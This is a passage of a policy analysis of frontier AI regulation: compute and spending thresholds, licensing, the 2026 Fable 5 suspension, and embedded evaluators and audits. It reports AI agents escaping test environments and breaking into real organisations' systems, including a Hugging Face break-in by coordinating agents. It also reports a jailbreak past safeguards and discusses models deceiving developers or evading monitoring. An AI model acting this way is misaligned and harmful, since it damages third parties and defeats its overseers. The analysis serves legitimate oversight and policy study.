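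McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described hundreds of agents coordinating to get around security controls. But a lower threshold might not have made OpenAI report the break-in. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The other requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a break-in with no injuries met none of these tests. A state that wanted to learn about such events early would need to widen its definition of an incident as well as lower the threshold.

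### A developer that splits itself into affiliates

Suppose a developer forms three companies, each with $400 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending. California's SB 53 adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so the group has $1.2 billion and doesn't avoid the law by splitting. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no such provision. A legislature could add one by copying California's language. Otherwise, a court would have to treat the three companies as one for the law to cover them.

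Splitting the training between affiliates might be a better way to avoid SB 53. One company could do the first stage with 7 × 10^25 operations, and its sister company could do the reinforcement learning with 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold, and it combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing. Under a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

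The EU's threshold is harder to avoid in this way, because it applies to the total computing behind a model. The New York and Illinois laws share California's weakness to the extent that they copy its definitions.

### A small team that improves an open model

Suppose ten people download a leading open model and spend $200,000 making it much better at breaking into computers. The team has not crossed the 10^26 threshold itself, even if the original model did, so it is not a frontier developer in California. It also earns far too little to count as a large one in New York or Illinois. The $1 billion spending trigger is meant to exclude teams this small, and even Michigan's bill would not cover it.

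The EU comes somewhat closer, because someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties. But the Commission's guidelines normally expect this only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and an improvement that needs little computing would fall far short. The original developer still has to assess the model it released, and could be asked to consider how easily others might modify it.

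California's legislators knew about this gap. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. A compute threshold low enough to catch the team would also catch thousands of harmless projects. Use-based law fits this case better, since hacking is already a crime, but it usually applies after the damage is done. Rules that apply before a developer releases a model for anyone to download may be more useful here.

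### A developer that keeps its best model to itself

SB 53 covers internal deployment more directly than most AI laws. A model can count as a frontier model even if nobody outside the company uses it. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule.

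The public learns much less, because a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, and the summaries of internal risk are confidential. The state receives the company's account of its own assessment, but SB 53 gives it no general right to inspect the model.

The revenue test also creates a loophole for developers with no revenue. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and used its only model to build a better one would have to report critical incidents, but not publish a safety framework or send the state any summaries. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face one even if it failed to report an incident. The New York and Illinois laws would not cover it either if it fell below their thresholds for a large developer. A trigger set at $1 billion of research spending would cover it, which is the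 best practical argument for measuring what a company spends on AI instead of what it sells.

The EU rules mainly apply once a company places a model on the European market. They can also cover a model that the company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it sells there. A model that only helps researchers design its successor would probably fall outside the rules until the company used it commercially.

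In November 2026 California's governor published recommendations that would go much further, including a power to limit the use of AI to build its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill, SB 27, that would restrict this kind of internal deployment. It combines a spending trigger with a model trigger, covering only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

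Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would cap the share of computing power that such a developer devotes to frontier research. After each change to a frontier model, the company would also have to wait before using the model to automate its own research, though it could sell the model to customers in the meantime. That reverses the usual order, in which a developer's staff have a model before anyone else. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and hope the bill will slow AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorsed it, but wrote that a year earlier he would have worried too much about officials applying such a law badly or too aggressively.

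### A powerful company that runs on rented models

None of the four laws in the table would normally treat a company as a frontier developer just for renting AI. A bank that has replaced its credit officers with agents, or a trading firm with ten employees and thousands of agents, could be enormously profitable and affect millions of people without training a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would not cover either, because neither company spends anything on frontier research.

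The laws still reach these companies indirectly through their suppliers. If the danger is that a model can help someone build a weapon, the supplier is best placed to find and reduce it, and one set of tests protects every customer. But the supplier may know little about how a customer such as a bank has connected its agents, which decisions they make, or whether anyone there can overrule them, so a model that passed every test could still do harm at the bank.

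Use-based law can reach that kind of harm. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as assessing people's credit, although they have not yet taken effect, and California's No Robo Bosses Act applies to employers regardless of who made their software. Bank supervisors can also examine how banks lend, but a company in a less regulated business might have no equivalent supervisor.

Rules for frontier developers therefore cover only some AI-enabled corporations. Lowering the compute or research threshold would not cover the others, which may do no training or research. An entity-based law for them would need another measure, such as how many people depend on a company's automated decisions. Lawmakers could also use the share of work that AI does, but even Anthropic found that laborious to estimate for its own research, and a company could avoid the law by keeping a few more employees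 as nominal supervisors. It would be simpler to cover companies above a certain size in sectors where failure would hurt many people, much as bank supervisors already do, and then ask how each company uses AI.

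## Government permission before a model is released

Most laws on frontier AI let a developer release a model whenever it chooses, provided it publishes certain documents and reports serious incidents. Under licensing, the developer would first need approval from a public authority. The idea gained support in Washington in spring 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay on the legal site Just Security. By the summer the government was influencing when two leading developers could sell their newest models, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

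### How licensing differs from notification, testing and recall

Under a notification duty, a developer must tell the government about a model but need not wait for a reply. In the EU, a company has two weeks to tell the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. In voluntary testing, officials examine a model with the developer's consent, and the developer may release it regardless of what they find. A recall withdraws a model that people are already using.

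If officials do nothing, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, while one subject only to notification or recall can go on sale. This difference is one way to recognise a licence. A waiting period is a borderline case. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A similar rule for AI would delay every launch, but an overworked agency couldn't block one by failing to answer.

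A filing requirement can also work much like a licence in practice. In China, companies normally wait until the regulator has accepted the required filing before they open a chatbot to the public.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described how milder duties could become stricter over time. A developer that has to notify the government of a large training run might later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as organisers of rocket launches and some hazardous biological experiments already do. A duty to share test results could become a "release gate", where regulators use independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a model. Belfield suggested that governments could enforce such rules by allowing only compliant companies to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

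### The argument for licensing

Supporters of licensing have to show that some harms cannot be undone, that some of the harm falls on people other than the developer, and that tests can detect the danger in time to prevent it. If all three are true, a government that waits for damage will act too late, and a developer that decides alone will take too many risks.

The claim about irreversible harm applies most clearly to open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, and no order can recall those copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. A recall may therefore be enough for many hosted models, but it would come too late if a user had already obtained instructions for making a pathogen.

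Developers also receive the revenue from an early launch while other people carry much of the risk. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but an epidemic could cost more than the company is worth, and its victims might never prove that a particular model helped cause it. Lawsuits and reputation encourage care, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to. But the threat of damages adds little further incentive once the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay.

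The claim about tests is the hardest to defend. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, a licensing authority would have to decide how much risk to accept, because requiring perfect resistance would rule out every model.

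### The cost of a wrong decision

An authority can wrongly approve a dangerous model or wrongly block a safe one. To compare the two mistakes, suppose that releasing a dangerous model does $200 billion of damage, and that the public loses $1 billion for each month it waits for a new model. Suppose also that every review takes 30 days, and that the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models but flag 10 percent of safe ones, whose developers then need two more months to clear them.

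If two in every 100 models are dangerous, releasing 100 models without licensing costs $400 billion. With licensing, an average of 0.4 dangerous models are still released, costing $80 billion. False alarms cost about $20 billion and the 30-day reviews cost $100 billion, so the total is about $200 billion, half the cost without licensing. But if only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, releasing 100 models costs $20 billion without licensing and about $124 billion with it.

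In the second case, most of the loss comes from delaying safe models, so whether licensing is worthwhile depends heavily on how long the review takes. The table shows this for three review periods that officials and companies discussed in Washington in 2026.

| Length of review | Licensing is worthwhile if more than this share of models is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4 percent (1 in 240) |
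| 30 days | 0.75 percent (1 in 130) |
| 90 days | 2 percent (1 in 50) |

If the damage were $2 trillion, a 30-day review would be worthwhile even if only about one model in 1,300 were dangerous. Nobody has good data on the damage or the share of dangerous models, so people may disagree about licensing because they assume different numbers.

Delay can also make people less safe, because engineers use AI to find and repair the software flaws that attackers look for. A regulator could reduce this harm by reviewing a model while the developer finishes its own tests, and by giving these engineers early access. A deadline for its decision would also help, because officials have a reason to be too cautious. They will face an inquiry if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost if they block a safe one.

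### Start-ups and internal use

Licensing could keep new companies out, since a large developer can pay for lawyers and testers more easily than a start-up can. Licensing only the largest developers would reduce this problem. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes rules only for developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations. Kaplan's figures for Claude suggest that the threshold for operations may already be too high. ARI proposes that the regulator review it at fixed intervals.

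Requiring permission before release also doesn't restrict internal deployment. While a developer waited for permission, its staff could keep using the model to design the next one, and a longer wait would widen the gap between what the company could do and what the public had seen. Belfield's proposal to require approval before training would deal with this, but officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. ARI instead counts internal use as deployment, so the same safety standards would apply whoever used the model. That seems the better solution, although it is harder to enforce than a rule on public launches, because only someone with access to the company's systems can see what its staff are running.

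### The executive order and the June letter

The White House nearly adopted a longer review. In May, Trump withdrew a draft order hours before a signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases.

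On 2 June, Trump signed the 30-day version, which disclaims mandatory licensing, as Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The 30 days come before the developer shares such a model with "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Those partners may get access before the public launch.

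Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It imposed the kind of licence requirement that Rozenshtein had expected. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted access by foreign nationals from every country. The essay adds that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

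The two sides described the danger differently. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to use Fable for a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

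Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but others could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Based on the public evidence, the finding looks too minor to justify withdrawing the model worldwide. The government may have had other evidence, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details.

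Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

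### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

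The government met its deadline of 1 August to design the voluntary framework for future releases. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. People cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) said the administration had already told Commerce's testing centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models.

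The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and later sued. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found about the framework, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes keep secret, and privileged internal documents. It refused to release the records despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration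 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some companies know more about the AI review framework than the public does. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had read the framework by September, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for. But those risks don't explain why developers or members of Congress shouldn't be able to read the deadlines or the procedures for choosing partners and challenging decisions.

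### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, although no single step created one. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) added that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

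His employer often criticizes Trump, but people with different politics reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said the order created an involuntary approval system in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted arbitrarily and after the release.

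Under the strict definition, the United States does not license the release of AI models, because no published rule requires developers to get approval before launching one. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence, but only for foreign access to two named models that were already on sale, which is closer to a recall than to approval before release.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence of licensing in practice. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, had a finished model and wanted to launch it, but held back at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the government agreed. A developer cannot count on a court to clear a launch. Another essay on Just Security predicted in June that courts would immediately thwart any compulsory permit system without plausible backing in a statute, but Commerce's restrictions lasted 18 days without a ruling.

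For the leading American developers, a government request therefore works much like a licence requirement, as long as they believe Commerce would act again. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system, although ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases. The government also has much less leverage over a foreign company that publishes its weights abroad.

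### What a statute would add

Anthropic does not oppose giving the government power to block a model. In its June statement, it asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and define a procedure. Conner proposed temporary restrictions, mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

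Under ARI's more detailed proposal, only senior officials in offices named by the statute could issue an emergency order, after consulting technical advisers. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court decided, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

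Under these rules, the order that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June would have lapsed on Monday evening unless officials had gone to court. There, the government would have had to defend its reasons to a judge, who could have asked why Fable was more dangerous than models that could do the same things, and could have examined classified evidence in private. Anthropic might still have lost access for some time, since the order would have stayed in force during the case.

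The 72-hour rule resembles one that the Supreme Court imposed on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case, so that exhibitors did not have to sue for permission. It is unclear whether courts would treat model weights as speech, but Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The free-speech question matters most for open-weight models, where the case for approval before release is strongest. Thorlin (2026) found in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate these models.

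### Blocking powers in Congress and the EU

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal or law | Power over a model | Main limit | Status in early December 2026 |
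|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | An advanced model would need approval before release | Developers would have to wait for a decision | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
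| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate a model and restrict, withdraw or recall it | A developer needs no approval before release | Enforcement powers in force since 2 August 2026 |

Only the MONITOR Act would clearly create a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could stop a model without first setting binding standards for it to meet, so developers might find decisions hard to predict. The SAFE AI draft would reach furthest into a company's research, because a limit on the growth of capabilities could apply before the company had a model to release. It would also place government evaluators inside companies.

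The European Commission has the legal power that its American counterparts lack, but it normally uses it after a model has gone on sale, so a dangerous model could remain available while the Commission investigates. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. This gives developers more protection than Anthropic had in June.

The Commission has not yet used these powers against a leading developer. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would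 not by itself take any model off the market.

Some lawyers quoted in the October coverage argued that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's authority. The exemption covers research and testing before a company places a model on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The companies could say that they meant to test their agents in a closed environment, and the Commission could answer that the agents reached real computers. If the companies are right, the Commission may be unable to act until a model is on the market, even if the model has already done damage during testing.

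## Inspectors, auditors and private verifiers

A power to block models is useful only if the government learns of the danger in time, and public testing bodies have too few staff to watch every developer closely. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outsiders do some of this monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made a similar promise at OpenAI. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Banks, factories and aircraft makers have had similar checks for decades, so there is evidence about when they work.

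### Three kinds of checker

A resident examiner is an outside supervisor who works inside a company with continuing access to its staff and records, as supervisors do at large banks. A periodic auditor comes at set intervals, compares the company's records with a standard and signs an opinion. A licensed private verifier is a business the government authorises to check other companies, and its certificates have legal effect.

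| | Resident bank examiner | Auditor of annual accounts | Licensed private verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A public supervisor | The company, usually through its board's audit committee | The company, from the verifiers the government has licensed |
| Who pays them | The supervisor, often out of fees from banks | The company | The company |
| What they see | Staff and records throughout the year | Records and controls that affect the accounts | Whatever the licence terms require the company to show |
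| What they may publish | Almost nothing | A short opinion | The certificate, and anything else the licence terms require |
| Whether they can stop anything | The supervisor can give the bank binding orders | No, though investors may avoid a company that fails its audit | They can refuse or withdraw the certificate |

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and likened the team to resident bank examiners (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other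 evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

METR differs from a bank examiner in two ways. Anthropic invited METR, and no law prevents the company from ending the arrangement. METR can also publish its findings but cannot order any change, whereas bank examiners keep their findings confidential and are backed by an agency that can give orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They suggest that a company could sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop a project, without waiting for a law to require it. They also propose testing that power under independent observation, because a company might otherwise discover in an emergency that it does not work.

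Giving outsiders access can still lead a company to find things it has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's staff found a fourth in August, because they had to assemble a complete record for METR and came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

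Redactions are a bigger problem for the public than for the examiners. In its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell roughly how much is missing.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, among other things, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of payment fits that standard well. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, is a less obvious fit. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Much of Accenture's revenue comes from helping other businesses adopt technology, including AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the models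 it tests. But a small nonprofit such as METR cannot examine every large developer, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

### METR's review of the misalignment risk

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review that it had begun under older and stricter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led only to small changes that did not affect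 the conclusions.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model misbehaved.

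METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training them to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

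METR's agreement with Anthropic is much less reassuring than a headline would suggest. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, the finding may not hold for the next model. The review also could not establish whether the models were misaligned, or whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch a model trying to evade it. To find out, the reviewers would have needed to test the models and the monitoring themselves.

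METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed very little risk through automated research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field, suggested that the model was not capable enough to pose a greater risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Catching such errors is ordinary audit work, but judging whether a model might deceive its makers is much harder.

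In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argued that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An accountant can compare a company's books with published accounting rules, but someone checking a model for hidden aims has no settled method and may not be able to tell whether training has merely taught the model to pass the tests.

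### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots of embedded assessments with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. It points out that those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose from an earlier stage of development. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and will look at training, tests and internal use (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

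Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Under its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will have six weeks from early December to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. They will see at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' written reasoning and many records of past training runs. Transluce will take no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

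Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which is a serious gap. It also has no power to stop anything itself. But its complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Transluce can raise disputes with the committee directly. This partly addresses the worry that executives might not pass bad news to the committee in time.

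Critics compared the pilots with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to raise a sensitive concern on those terms, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

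Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the partners credible and the work valuable, particularly since OpenAI did it voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to do so. Unlike a review by METR, which developers can refuse, the audit will be a legal obligation.

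In other respects a yearly auditor is likely to be weaker than a resident examiner. If the audits work like financial audits, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. Leading developers released several models within a few weeks in autumn 2026, so a yearly visit could come long after staff had stopped using the model that mattered most. An unfavourable audit could embarrass a company or help the state bring a case, but it cannot block a release.

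Much will also depend on the standard auditors measure the company against. Developers in Illinois write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a company that had promised very little. The state has until 2028 to encourage better standards. One starting point is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document its pilot. AEF-1 would help readers judge how independent an audit was, but not how safe the model is.

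### How a regulatory market works

Illinois requires an audit, but a government could go further and license the auditors. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the law professor Gillian Hadfield (2026) recommends regulatory markets to bring private investment and new methods into regulation. She had developed the idea earlier with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

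1. The government sets a public goal, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents.
2. Private verifiers develop ways to meet the goal and apply for licences. The government grants a licence to those that can show their methods work.
3. The law requires every developer of a certain kind to hire a licensed verifier, but lets it choose which one.
4. The verifier sets detailed requirements for its clients and monitors them.
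5. The government measures the results and checks the verifiers' work. It can suspend or withdraw the licence of a verifier whose clients miss the goal.

Suppose the goal is for developers to notice within an hour whenever an AI agent leaves a test environment. One verifier might install software that monitors network traffic, while another might place engineers on site. The government would not need to know in advance which method works better, but it would need a reliable count of escapes, which developers and verifiers would both have reasons to underreport.

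Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers could choose to be certified by a private body. A developer would have to satisfy the body that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, victims could not sue it for damages when a customer misused its model. Ball doubted that one central regulator could adapt quickly enough, so he wanted the government to authorise several bodies and let them try different approaches.

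Under his plan, the government would periodically review each private body. If a body negligently overlooked serious violations, it could lose its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax verifier. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill with a similar design, listed grounds for withdrawing a verifier's authority, including failing to follow its own plan, losing its independence from industry, and using methods that new technology had made obsolete.

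The most reckless developer may not join a voluntary system. Hadfield's separate proposal for a national registry of frontier models offers stronger enforcement. Developers would have to give the government confidential information about each model's training, tests and known risks, and businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties. Officials could then halt a model's use by suspending its registration. If registration also required a certificate from a licensed verifier, the verifier could in effect keep a model off the market. Registration would do less to restrain a developer that only uses its model internally, since there would be no buyers to check it.

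A government may also hesitate to use its power over a verifier that has many clients. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. Three years later, American prosecutors settled a criminal tax-shelter case against KPMG instead of indicting it, partly because they feared losing another. An AI market with two or three capable verifiers would create the same problem, unless the government could replace a verifier's managers or gradually move its clients to other verifiers.

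### When verifiers compete by being lenient

A developer that can choose its verifier may prefer a lenient one. Suppose a verifier earns a profit of $10 million a year by doing its job properly and could earn $2 million more by being lenient. If losing its licence would cost it five years' profit, or $50 million, leniency pays unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by more than four percentage points. Disasters are rare, so a government that withdraws licences only after a disaster might never make the risk that high. Officials would need to look for lenient verifiers before anything went wrong.

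Banks in the United States once had a similar choice between federal supervisors, which depended on fees from the banks they oversaw. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, which the office also supervised, paid fees that made up more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, Bank of America bought the struggling Countrywide the same year, and Congress later abolished the office. Banks under other supervisors failed too, so these cases do not prove that competition between supervisors caused the office's weak supervision.

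Better evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial covering 473 plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

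Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

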